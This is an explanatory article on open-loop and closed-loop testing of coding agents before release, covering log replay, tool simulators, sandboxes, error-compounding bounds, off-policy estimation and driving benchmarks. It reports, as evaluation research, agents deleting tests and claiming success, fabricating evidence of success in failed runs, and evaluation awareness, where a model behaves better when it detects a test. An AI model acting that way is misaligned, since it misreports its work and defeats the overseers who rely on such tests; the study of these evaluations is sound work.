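# Open-loop and closed-loop simulation for testing coding agents before deployment

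## What open-loop and closed-loop tests of a coding agent are

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly issuing commands and edits and reading the results. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are examples. Before releasing a new model in such a product, a developer wants to know how often the model will fail at its tasks and how often it will do something users would object to. The unreleased model being tested is called the candidate model.

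Developers can test a candidate agent by replaying recordings of earlier runs, by having a second language model invent the results of the agent's commands, or by executing those commands on an isolated machine. In an open-loop test, what the agent sees next does not depend on what it just did, whereas in a closed-loop test it does. Open-loop tests are generally cheaper and easier to repeat, but they can mislead developers about a coding agent because it works by acting, looking at the result and acting again.

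### One run, step by step

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex. The harness, which is the program around the model, puts the user's request and some standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user.

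Suppose an online shop's software has a function, `page_count`, that calculates how many pages are needed to display a list of products. At 20 products per page, 41 products need three pages, but the function rounds down and returns two. A user asks the agent to fix it.

1. The agent opens the file with the function, and the harness returns the text of the file.
2. The agent edits the division so that it rounds up.
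3. The agent runs the project's tests, and the harness returns a test report.
4. The agent reads the report. If every test passes, it tells the user that the bug is gone. If a test fails, it goes back to the file.

Each command or edit is an action, and what it returns is the tool output. An action and its output make up one step. A turn covers everything from a user's message to the agent's closing reply, and Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. A run is one whole attempt at a task and may contain several turns. The trajectory is the full sequence of actions and outputs in a run. The prefix is the recorded beginning of a conversation or trajectory that a test reuses, up to the point where the tested model takes over.

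### Where the terms come from

The loop in this example has two links. The test report influences the agent's next action, and the agent's edit influences the next test report. Control engineers, who coined the terms, call a system open-loop when the first link is missing. A boiler on a timer is open-loop because it runs for a set hour however warm the house is, while a thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "open-loop" in this older sense, for an agent that makes a plan at the start and carries it out without looking at any results.

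In an open-loop test, the agent still reads every output and responds to it, but its actions don't affect what it receives next, like a thermostat wired to a recording of last week's temperatures. Researchers on self-driving cars use the term this way. *NuPlan* (2021), a benchmark for software that plans a car's path, has an open-loop task in which the planner proposes a path at every moment of a recorded drive. The benchmark scores each proposal but doesn't use it to steer the car. In the closed-loop tasks, the proposal moves a simulated car, and the other road users either follow their recorded paths whatever the car does ("non-reactive") or respond to it under the control of a model ("reactive"). The non-reactive version is closed-loop for the simulated car's movement but open-loop for the traffic, so a recorded vehicle may drive into the simulated car at a spot that was empty in the original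 drive. Tests of coding agents can also combine open-loop and closed-loop parts.

### Where a tool output comes from, and what it depends on

Discussions of agent testing tend to conflate two questions: whether a tool output is recorded, simulated or executed, and whether it depends on the candidate's own action. Recorded outputs are usually used in open-loop tests and executed outputs in closed-loop tests, but there are important exceptions.

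*VERSE* (2026), a method for improving agent harnesses, re-executes the commands and edits of a recorded run in order. Every output therefore comes from a real environment, but this does not close the loop because no model takes part. If a developer fed those outputs to a candidate, they would be responses to the actions in the recorded run, not to the candidate's own.

A simulated tool can close the loop. *PhGPO* (2026), a method for training models to plan long sequences of tool calls, sends each call to a second language model instead of executing it. The second model receives the tool's description, the arguments, the user's request and a shortened history of recent calls, and writes a plausible result. A model or program in this role is called a tool simulator. Its output depends on what the candidate has just done, so the loop is closed, at least in form. In the `page_count` example,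 the simulator could write a correct test report only if it worked out what the edited function returns for each tested number of products. If the edit had already dropped out of the shortened history, it could not affect the report, and the loop would be open again.

Sandboxed execution avoids this guesswork by running the agent's commands for real in an isolated container or virtual machine.

### The designs in use

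| Design | What the candidate does | What the test keeps fixed | Source of tool outputs | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the next action on a logged prefix | Proposes one action, or rates given ones | The whole history before that action | Recorded | Open |
| Regenerating one turn | Writes one new turn, with any tool calls in it | All earlier turns and the user's latest message | Recorded before the turn, simulated or executed within it | Open towards the user; closed within the turn if the tools respond |
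| Replaying a whole log | Works through a complete run | Every tool output | Recorded | Open |
| Forking a log and continuing live | Takes over partway and works to the end | Everything before the fork | Recorded before the fork, executed after it | Closed after the fork |
| Full run with a tool simulator | Works through a complete run | The task and the simulator | Simulated | Closed, as far as the simulator keeps track of the actions |
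| Full run in a sandbox | Works through a complete run | The task, the starting files and the installed software | Executed | Closed |
| Staged release | Works for a limited group of real users | Only the limit on who can use it | Executed on live systems | Closed, users included |

Scoring an agent's next action doesn't require a working environment. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes the procedure for agents that operate a phone. At each step of a reference trajectory, the model receives the history so far, and the evaluator compares its predicted action with the recorded one. A different action that would have worked just as well counts as a miss. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give this penalty as one reason open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree for self-driving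 cars.

Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, reduce the problem for coding agents by choosing carefully which step to test. They took successful recorded runs, repeated the task's tests after every code change and located the first edit that made the tests pass. At that step they measured the probability a model assigns to the recorded edit, and separately had the model choose between that edit and three alternatives that fail the tests. For comparison, they let the model write its own continuations and ran the tests on those. They did this with ten base models, which lack the later training that turns them into agents, and compared the resulting rankings with the finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. The rank correlations were 0.964 for the probability, 0.903 for the multiple choice and 0.988 for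 the executed continuations, where 1 would mean an identical order. So an open-loop score that takes little compute can be a good guide to which model is better. However, a rank correlation does not measure how often any of the models fails, which a developer needs to know before a release.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) regenerate a single turn of a real conversation with an older model. They cut the conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the candidate model write the next response. The user never replies to the candidate, so the test is open-loop towards the user. The candidate may still call tools many times within the turn. For OpenAI's internal Codex traffic, a simulator answered those calls, which made the test closed-loop towards the tools. The team used a simulator because an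 unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the damage they were trying to forecast.

In a replay of a whole log, the developer reuses all the recorded tool outputs. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes this for an agent that diagnoses database faults. A new model receives the old tool results, and the evaluator checks whether it draws the same conclusions. This is most plausible for an agent that mainly reads, since a log file has the same contents whoever opens it. Even so, the new model may ask for something that the old one never looked at. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, by default stops the replay with an error when a call has no recorded response. The system in *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) is more permissive. It answers the second call to a given tool with the second recorded output for that tool, and raises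 an error only if the number of calls changes. Stopping at the first mismatch keeps the new model from receiving false outputs, but then the only replays that reach the end are those in which it behaved much like the old model.

A fork is a point in a recorded run where the evaluator rebuilds the state and lets a model continue live. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) rebuilds the state of SWE-bench runs by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh container. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports exact reconstruction for 70 of 94 SWE-bench runs, but the other 24 printed values that change between executions, such as random tokens.

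Staged release comes last in the table because it exposes real people to the candidate. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations before evaluating them live. Each batch of 100 conversations takes under ten minutes. In the simulation, tools that would change something return invented responses, while read-only tools may stay connected. Nubank therefore doesn't test side effects or the behaviour of its own systems until the live stage.

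### How a replayed test report misleads

In the `page_count` example, the older model might have repaired the function badly by adding one to the result instead of rounding up. This would give the right answer for 41 products but three pages instead of two for 40, so the recorded test report would contain a failure. If the candidate made the correct edit during a replay of this run and then ran the tests, it would still receive the old report. An evaluator relying on that report would wrongly count a failure against the candidate.

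Now reverse the roles. The older model rounded up correctly and its recorded report shows every test passing. The candidate adds one, receives the passing report and tells the user that all is well. This time the replay has hidden a real failure.

Scoring the candidate by running the tests on its final files, and ignoring the replayed report, only partly solves this problem. After the false failure, the candidate may have undone its correct edit, in which case the final files are wrong because of the replay. After the false pass, the tests do expose the bad edit, but in a real run the candidate would have read about the failing case and had a chance to fix the edit.

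Chawla and Koul measured the first kind of error in a small experiment. They built six recorded incidents, including a refund whose amount came from the order number, and tested new versions of the tool's code with the same model. When the test replayed every output, it failed the faulty code, the repaired code and harmless rewordings in all six cases, because the tool never ran and its code could not affect the result. When the test replayed only the model's first response and ran the tool live, it failed the faulty code and passed the other two every time. They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The full replay detected none of these changes and the partly live test detected 51, though 110 were undetectable by any test built from those recordings. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and checks themselves, so the experiment shows how such errors arise but not how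 common they are in practice.

The direction of the error depends on the recordings. Logs of failed runs make a candidate look worse than it is, and logs of successful runs make it look better. In the extreme case, the score depends only on the recorded reports, so if the old model failed in 30% of the recorded runs, every candidate gets a 30% failure rate. Gonuguntla's forked runs, which involve real models, also contain errors in both directions.

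### Kinds of failure, and rates per turn and per run

A coding agent can fail its task or misbehave, and evaluators look for the two in different places. They judge task failure by the outcome, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as the final state of the environment, not what the agent wrote about it. SWE-bench Verified accepts a solution only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others, so it would reject the edit that adds one for breaking other tests. Misbehaviour concerns how the agent went about the work, so evidence of it is often in the trajectory. For example, deleting the test for 40 products and then announcing success is misbehaviour, but giving up and admitting it is only a task failure.

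Replay can also distort the count of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour, so a false failure report may lead a candidate to delete a test that it would otherwise have left alone. They also warn that small mismatches between a test and real use can produce evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises it is being tested. A failure report on visibly correct code seems to be such a mismatch, and a candidate that detects it may behave better than it would with users.

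A failure rate is the share of turns, or of whole runs, in which a defined failure occurs, and the two rates can differ greatly. For example, if 1,000 runs of 20 turns each include 40 turns with misbehaviour, the rate per turn is 0.2%. The rate per run is 4% if those 40 turns are all in different runs, but only 0.2% if they are all in two runs. Regenerating single turns gives a rate per turn, and converting it to a rate per run requires knowing how failures cluster and how one error leads to the next.

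Because many of these rates are tiny, researchers often measure a forecast's accuracy by its multiplicative error, which is the larger of forecast divided by actual and actual divided by forecast. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000. Forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both off by a factor of 1.5, written 1.5×. The two errors count as equal, although only the forecast of 6.67 underestimates how much misbehaviour will occur after release.

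## How errors at single steps add up to failed runs

One wrong step can ruin a run or delay it by a few seconds, depending on what the agent does next. An open-loop test does not show what the agent does next, and it measures the rate of wrong steps in situations that a different model created. Years before coding agents existed, researchers worked out how much these limitations can matter in imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert.

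### The states that an agent meets

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action in a given state. A language model with fixed settings is a policy. For a coding agent, the state consists of the files and processes on the machine and the text in the model's context. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) defines a policy's distribution of states at step t as how likely each state is at that step when the policy has chosen every earlier action. Averaging these distributions over all the steps of a run gives the policy's overall distribution of states.

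Policies that behave differently reach different states. In the `page_count` example, suppose the older model always read the test file before editing, while the candidate edits straight away. The candidate will often see a failing report for a test it has never read. The older model's logs contain no such state, so a score on those logs doesn't measure how the candidate handles it. In principle, a candidate could act perfectly in every logged state and still act disastrously in the states that follow its first unusual command. Machine-learning researchers call this mismatch between test data and conditions of use distribution shift. Collecting more logs from the older model does not reduce it, because the candidate's own actions cause it.

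### How much damage a small error rate can do

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how badly a learner can do if it copies an expert almost perfectly. The limit uses three quantities:

- T is the number of steps in a run.
- ε is the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert meets.
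- J is the expected total cost of a run, where each step costs between 0 and 1. If a wrong step costs 1 and a right one 0, J is the expected number of wrong steps.

The bound is J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε. Until its first mistake, the learner is in states that the expert could have reached, so ε applies. The chance of a mistake within T steps is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is Tε. After the mistake, the learner may be in a state that the expert never visited, where ε does not limit its error rate. In the worst case, each remaining step adds 1 to the run's total, and at most T steps remain. Multiplying Tε by T gives T²ε.

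With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, T²ε is 100, the total for a run in which every step goes wrong, so the bound rules out nothing at that length. The bound is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues point out that some problems reach it. They also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. If the program errs 1% of the time when it receives the correct previous item, it can be expected to make one mistake in 100 steps. When it has to continue from its own previous output, their formula gives about 29 mistakes.

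A smaller bound holds when errors are easy to correct. Ross and colleagues show that the learner's extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound follows from comparing a series of runs. The expert carries out the first run alone, the learner takes the first step in the next run, then the first two steps, and so on until the learner does everything. Each run changes one action from the run before. That action is wrong with probability ε on average, and a wrong action adds at most u. There are T such changes, so the total extra cost is at most uTε.

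If the expert could recover from an error within a few steps, u is small and the damage grows in proportion to the length of the run. For example, a bad edit to a file under version control is easy to revert. But if the agent deletes the only copy of a database, u can be as large as T, and the damage can again grow as T²ε.

In the milder bound, ε is the learner's error rate in the states its own actions lead to. Ross and colleagues collected those states by letting the learner act, then asked the expert what it would have done in each one and trained the learner on the answers. They call this method DAgger. A developer who wants the corresponding error rate for a candidate also has to let the candidate act, because testing on logs alone does not measure it.

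Both bounds count every departure from the expert as an error. But a candidate model should differ from its predecessor, and it leaves the logged states whenever it does the task in another good way. A model that makes few real errors can therefore still diverge from the log. Later comparisons of recorded and live runs measure how soon coding agents diverge.

### Two agents with the same open-loop score

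Two agents that both err on 1% of logged steps can fail at very different rates over 100-step runs if one repairs more of its errors. An agent that never repairs an error succeeds only if all 100 steps go right. The probability of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the agent fails in about 63% of runs. An agent that repairs nine errors in ten has a 0.1% chance of a lasting error at each step and fails in about 10% of runs. An open-loop test that scores single logged steps gives both agents the same 1% error rate, because it doesn't carry their mistakes into later steps. A developer who assumed no repair would overestimate the second agent's failure rate by a factor of almost seven.

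The gap depends on the length of the run:

| Share of errors repaired | Failed runs at 20 steps | At 100 steps | At 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| Half | 10% | 39% | 78% |
| Nine in ten | 2% | 10% | 26% |

These figures assume that errors are independent and that every step carries the same 1% risk, regardless of the task, what happened earlier in the run, and whether the agent is in a logged state or one it produced itself. They also assume that an error, once repaired, has no effect on later steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make the same assumptions about risk, but without any repair, to calculate how long a run can be before half of all attempts fail. They get 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy per step allows much longer runs. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in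 LLMs* (2026) presents a calculation through 196 dependent tool calls as evidence against the pessimism that such formulas encourage.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, and this alone can change the share of runs that fail. An agent that errs on 10% of steps in one task out of ten, and never in the others, still averages 1% per step. If it repairs no errors, it fails nearly every run of the hard task and no others, so about 10% of its runs fail overall. This is the same failure rate as that of the agent that repairs nine errors in ten.

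The same ambiguity affects attempts to infer the risk per step from success rates on short and long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute a human would need for the task, but later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curves of success against task length cannot show which is true, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as a falling risk. Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short and a long task. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt.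 An error rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too low for long ones, even before the agent has made a mistake.

### How often agents recover

The assumption that agents differ in their ability to recover is realistic. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,403 errors in recorded runs on desktop and web tasks and found that the agents had repaired 725 of them, or 52%. On desktop tasks where all three of the models they compared made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 44% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64%. A score on single logged steps does not measure this difference. Repairing only some errors brought no visible benefit. Agents completed the task in 60% of the runs in which they repaired every error, 18% of those in which they repaired some, and 21% of those in which they repaired none.

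*LH-Bench* (2026) reports that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI corrected 70% of 590 errors while turning graphic designs into working code. The rate was above 85% when the agent received a structured message like a compiler's, but only 17% for ambiguous signals about configuration. A simulator that gives clearer error messages than the real tool could therefore make a candidate look better at recovering than it is, and one that gives vaguer messages could make it look worse.

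Weaker models recover from errors less often. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports a recovery rate of 19% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two tool-use benchmarks. *RepoLaunch* (2026) compares failed runs on software tasks and finds that loops of repeated editing errors account for less than 4% of failures among recent models, against 23.4% for GPT-4. The studies' recovery rates are not comparable because they define errors differently, and a rejected command is much easier to notice than a false assumption about the task.

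*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs by seven models, most of them from 2025, on command-line tasks. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error, so treating every error as a failure would have rejected most of the successes. In the failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7 of 27, and the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. A test that stops after a few steps could include the decisive error but end before any sign of it appears.

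The same runs show why misbehaviour may be absent from logs of successful work. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that 84% of these fabrications occurred at or after the point from which the agent never recovered. The agents' own errors had led to the states that prompted the fabrication. If a developer tests a candidate only on prefixes from successful runs, the candidate rarely has a failure to cover up.

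### Errors that make further errors more likely

Independence also fails if a mistake raises the chance of the next one. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task in which every step is trivial. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers. Each message then names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at the hundredth message. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they also did worse when the history contained errors.

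However, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were just as accurate even when all the earlier answers were wrong. The researchers suggest that training for task success makes a model less likely to continue a pattern, and that a model which works out each answer afresh has less need to refer to its earlier ones. Current coding agents generally reason before acting, so the effect is probably weaker in them than in models that do not reason. But a coding agent cannot ignore its history in the same way, because it has to keep track of what it has already changed.

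Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, tested whether failed actions make an agent less likely to succeed in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40% of runs without failed actions, but in only 7% of those where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Much of that gap could arise because hard tasks cause both errors and failed runs. To isolate the effect of the errors, the researchers stopped runs partway, inserted one to three failed actions that had changed nothing in the environment, and let the agent continue. Success fell by 4 to 9 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length also lowered success, but by 2 to 4 points less. That difference is the effect of the failed actions themselves, and it is far smaller than the gap in the raw comparison.

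An error in a coding agent's run usually remains in both the files and the context, and a replayed output can make the two disagree. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, created such disagreements in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. They paused an agent just after it wrote to a database, then separately varied whether the record reported success and whether the database contained the change. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then continued the run. When the change was missing, the models completed 28% of tasks after a false report of success, compared with 45% after a true report of failure. When the change was present, they completed 38% after a false report of failure, compared with 49% after a true report of success. The mismatched test reports in the `page_count` replays are the same kind of contradiction.

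### Why replay works for one-step choices

Replay is sound when a choice has no effect on later states. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) used replay to test programs that choose which story to feature on Yahoo's front page. For a share of visitors, Yahoo had picked the story at random from about 20 and logged whether the visitor clicked. The researchers had the program being tested choose a story for each logged visit. If it chose the story the visitor had seen, they counted the visit and any click. Otherwise they discarded the visit.

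The random choice is essential because it makes the matching visits a fair sample of all visits. If Yahoo had shown sports stories mainly to sports fans, the matches would have made any program that chose sports look better than it was. The method also requires that one visitor's click does not influence the next visitor. This was only roughly true at Yahoo, since people who have already seen a story may be less likely to click on it, so the researchers counted consecutive views of the same story as one. Over ten days in November 2009, the replayed click rates were very close to those in live use.

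The method discards 19 visits in 20. It would discard nearly all of an agent's runs, because the candidate would have to match the log at every step. With 20 equally likely actions per step, one run in 400 would match for two steps and about one in ten trillion would match for ten. The method also needs logged actions that were chosen at random from a fixed list, and an older coding agent doesn't choose its commands that way.

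### Reweighting longer runs

Importance sampling keeps all the logged runs but weights them unequally. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes how to calculate the weights. For each logged action, the evaluator divides the new policy's probability of taking it by the old policy's probability, then multiplies these ratios over the run to get the run's weight. To estimate the new policy's average outcome, the evaluator multiplies each run's outcome by its weight and averages the results over the log. This estimate is correct on average if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take.

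The ratios multiply across steps. If the new model gives each logged action half the old probability, the run's weight after 20 steps is 0.5 to the power of 20, or about one in a million. Such a run contributes almost nothing, so the estimate depends on a few runs with very large weights.

For example, suppose the old model chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step, while the new model prefers one of them three to one. The new model's probability divided by the old model's is 1.5 for the preferred action and 0.5 for the other. A run's weight is the product of these ratios, so a run of 20 preferred actions has a weight of about 3,300. By a common rule of thumb, the effective sample size is the number of runs divided by the average squared weight, which is 87 for 20-step runs. So 1,000 logged runs are equivalent to about 12 runs of the new model. At 100 steps, a billion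 logged runs would be equivalent to less than one.

The candidate and its predecessor may differ less than this at most steps, but a coding agent's action is a whole command or edit made up of many tokens, each with its own ratio. Importance sampling is more useful for failures near the start of a run. Jiang and Li describe a step-by-step version that weights each step's outcome only by the ratios up to that step, so estimating misbehaviour at step 3 takes three ratios instead of a hundred.

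Their doubly robust estimator reduces the noise further by adding a predictive model. The model first predicts how a run will turn out under the new policy, and the evaluator then uses the logged outcomes to correct the prediction. Leaving aside any discount for later steps, the estimate at each step is

V̂(s) + ρ × (r + V′ − Q̂(s, a)).

Here V̂(s) is the predicted outcome from state s if the new policy acts, and Q̂(s, a) is the predicted outcome after the logged action a. The ratio for that action is ρ, the outcome observed at this step is r, and V′ is the same estimate calculated for the next step. If the predictions are good, the bracket is close to zero, so multiplying it by a large ratio adds little noise. If they are bad, the estimate is noisier but still correct on average as long as the ratios are known. The method gets its name from cases where the evaluator must estimate the ratios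 too. It then still gives the right answer in large samples if either the ratios or the predictions are right. A similar principle allows a few executed runs to correct many simulated ones.

Some later methods avoid multiplying ratios over a whole run. One approach compares how often the two policies visit each state, and *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) builds on it. This approach helps when different runs return to the same states, as a robot's might. A coding agent's state includes its entire history, so two runs rarely share a state after they diverge. Jiang and Li treat a state that consists of the whole history as the hardest case for evaluation from logs.

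Weighting logged runs can't show the outcome of an action that never appears in the log. If the older model never deleted a failing test in any logged run, importance sampling estimates the candidate's rate of deleting tests as exactly zero, even if the candidate often deletes them. The doubly robust estimator relies entirely on its predictions for such actions, and Jiang and Li warn that the bias in these predictions is hard to quantify from the data. Developers especially want to discover new kinds of misbehaviour before a release. To find them, they have to let the candidate take the new action and give it a response from a simulator or a real machine.

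## Driving simulators where open-loop and closed-loop scores disagreed

The T²ε bound caps the damage small errors can do, but it doesn't predict how much they do in practice. Self-driving car researchers have measured this by scoring the same driving programs twice, once on recorded drives (open-loop) and once in control of a simulated car (closed-loop). The two scores often disagreed, and in one benchmark they ranked the programs in nearly opposite orders. None of these comparisons used a real road, so the closed-loop scores also depend on how good the simulator is.

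### Steering error and completed journeys

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 neural networks to steer a car in CARLA, a simulator of town traffic. Each network received a camera image, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and returned a steering angle. The networks learned to imitate drives by an automated expert that had the exact position of every car and pedestrian. They differed in depth, training method and amount of training data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours.

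For the open-loop score, the researchers averaged the squared difference between the network's steering angle and the expert's at each moment of a recorded drive. For the closed-loop score, they let the network steer on 25 journeys among other cars and pedestrians and counted how often it reached the destination. They repeated both measurements at 11 points during each network's training, in the town from the training data and in a new town with different weather.

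Among the half of the networks with the lower steering error, the correlation between steering error and success in the new town was only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Leaving out the other half narrows the range of scores, which tends to weaken a correlation, but a developer would be choosing from the better half anyway. Two of the networks had the same steering error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 14 of its 25 journeys and the other completed 1.

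The correlation rose to 0.54 on recordings in which the researchers had occasionally jolted the expert's steering, so that the drive included recoveries. Adding images from two side cameras, pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, raised it to 0.77. A side camera's image resembles the view from a car that has turned off course, so it tests how the network would steer after a mistake. Two closed-loop measures, the success rate and the distance driven between infractions, also had a correlation of 0.77 with each other. NAVSIM and pseudo-simulation, two newer driving tests, are also designed to extract more information from recordings.

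Changing the error measure also helped. Absolute error, which gives less weight to large misses than squared error does, reached 0.61 on the plain recordings. Sorting the angles into left, straight and right and counting the mismatches reached 0.65. Adding up errors over consecutive moments didn't improve the result further, although the researchers had expected it to detect a car drifting steadily to one side.

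Codevilla and colleagues examined two networks with similar average prediction accuracy. One crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trials. On the recorded drive, both networks often deviated from the expert, and the researchers saw no obvious difference in quality, except that the first network made one large, brief error in a turn. Such an error can cause a crash but hardly changes the average over a long recording.

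Codevilla and colleagues also tested how well steering error would help a developer choose between variants of a network. In 12 choices, the variant with the lowest squared error drove best 6 times. Choosing at random would have been right about 5 times. Choosing by how often the network missed the expert's steering angle by more than 10% was right 10 times. The networks were small and controlled only the steering, while the expert controlled the accelerator and brake, and the researchers caution that the exact correlations may not hold on real roads.

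### Three scores from the same recordings

In nuPlan, the open-loop and closed-loop tests start from the same recorded situations. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe the finished version, with 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. It produces three scores:

- **Open-loop.** The benchmark compares each path that the planner proposes with the human driver's path over the next 3, 5 and 8 seconds. The score combines errors in position and direction. A proposal counts as a miss if it strays too far from the human path, for example by more than 8 metres within 5 seconds. If more than 30% of the proposals are misses, the scenario scores zero.
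- **Closed-loop, non-reactive.** Each simulated drive lasts 15 seconds, with replayed traffic. The benchmark averages four sub-scores: time to a possible collision (weight 5), progress (5), respect for the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). It then multiplies the average by penalty factors, which are zero if the car causes a collision with a vehicle or person, leaves the road or makes too little progress. A flawless but uncomfortable drive would score 14/16, or 87.5 out of 100, and a perfect drive that ends in such a collision would score 0.
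- **Closed-loop, reactive.** The scoring is the same, but a simple formula controls the other vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording.

The formula is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, which gives a car's acceleration as

dv/dt = a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²).

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s* the gap it should keep, and a its maximum acceleration. The exponent δ controls how quickly acceleration fades near the target speed. On an empty road, the car speeds up until v reaches v₀. As the gap shrinks towards s*, the last term approaches 1 and the car stops accelerating or brakes. An IDM car stays in the middle of its lane and responds only to what is in front of it.

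Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, used IDM as a planner as well, and compared it with learned planners and their own designs on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios:

| Planner | How it works | Open-loop | Closed-loop, non-reactive | Closed-loop, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Follows the lane and the formula above | 38 | 76 | 77 |
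| PlanCNN | Learned from human drives, without the car's own speed as an input | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Urban Driver | Learned from human drives | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned from human drives, using a graph of the lanes | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PDM-Open | Small network that receives only the lane's centreline and the car's own recent motion | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 variants of IDM and picks the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |
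| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with a learned correction to the later part of the path | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Log replay | Repeats the human driver's path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open has the highest open-loop score of any planner, although it receives no information about other cars, but it ranks near the bottom by closed-loop score. The rank correlation between the open-loop and reactive scores is −0.77 for the first six planners in the table. Adding PDM-Hybrid changes it to −0.36, so the correlation depends heavily on the choice of planners. The open-loop score measures resemblance to a human driver and the closed-loop score measures driving, so PDM-Open's drop from 86 to 54 doesn't show how much the open-loop test underestimated failures.

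PDM-Closed's closed-loop score is inflated because it chooses among its 15 variants with a function that closely resembles the benchmark's own scoring. However, *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports a non-reactive score of 90.0 for a textbook planner that doesn't use such a function. Karnchanachari and colleagues point out that IDM could benefit in the reactive test because the other cars follow similar rules. Yet IDM scores almost the same, 76, when those cars replay their recorded movements.

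### How a planner can predict well and drive badly

Dauner and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a scenario in which IDM chooses a different lane from the human driver. It gets a high closed-loop score because the car stays on the road, but a low open-loop score because its path is far from the human's. PDM-Open predicts the human's lane correctly. Once it controls the car, though, it makes small errors, and after half a second it is extending them into its next predictions, until the car leaves the road. These errors never accumulate in the open-loop test because the test resets the car to the human's position before every prediction.

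A planner can earn much of its open-loop score without making decisions about traffic. When Dauner and colleagues gave PDM-Open only the car's current motion as input, it still scored 69 in open loop, higher than PlanCNN, whose inputs include a map and the surrounding traffic. A car's speed and direction largely determine where it will be a few seconds later. The researchers also cut IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth of its original value, which raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but lowered its reactive score from 77 to 54.

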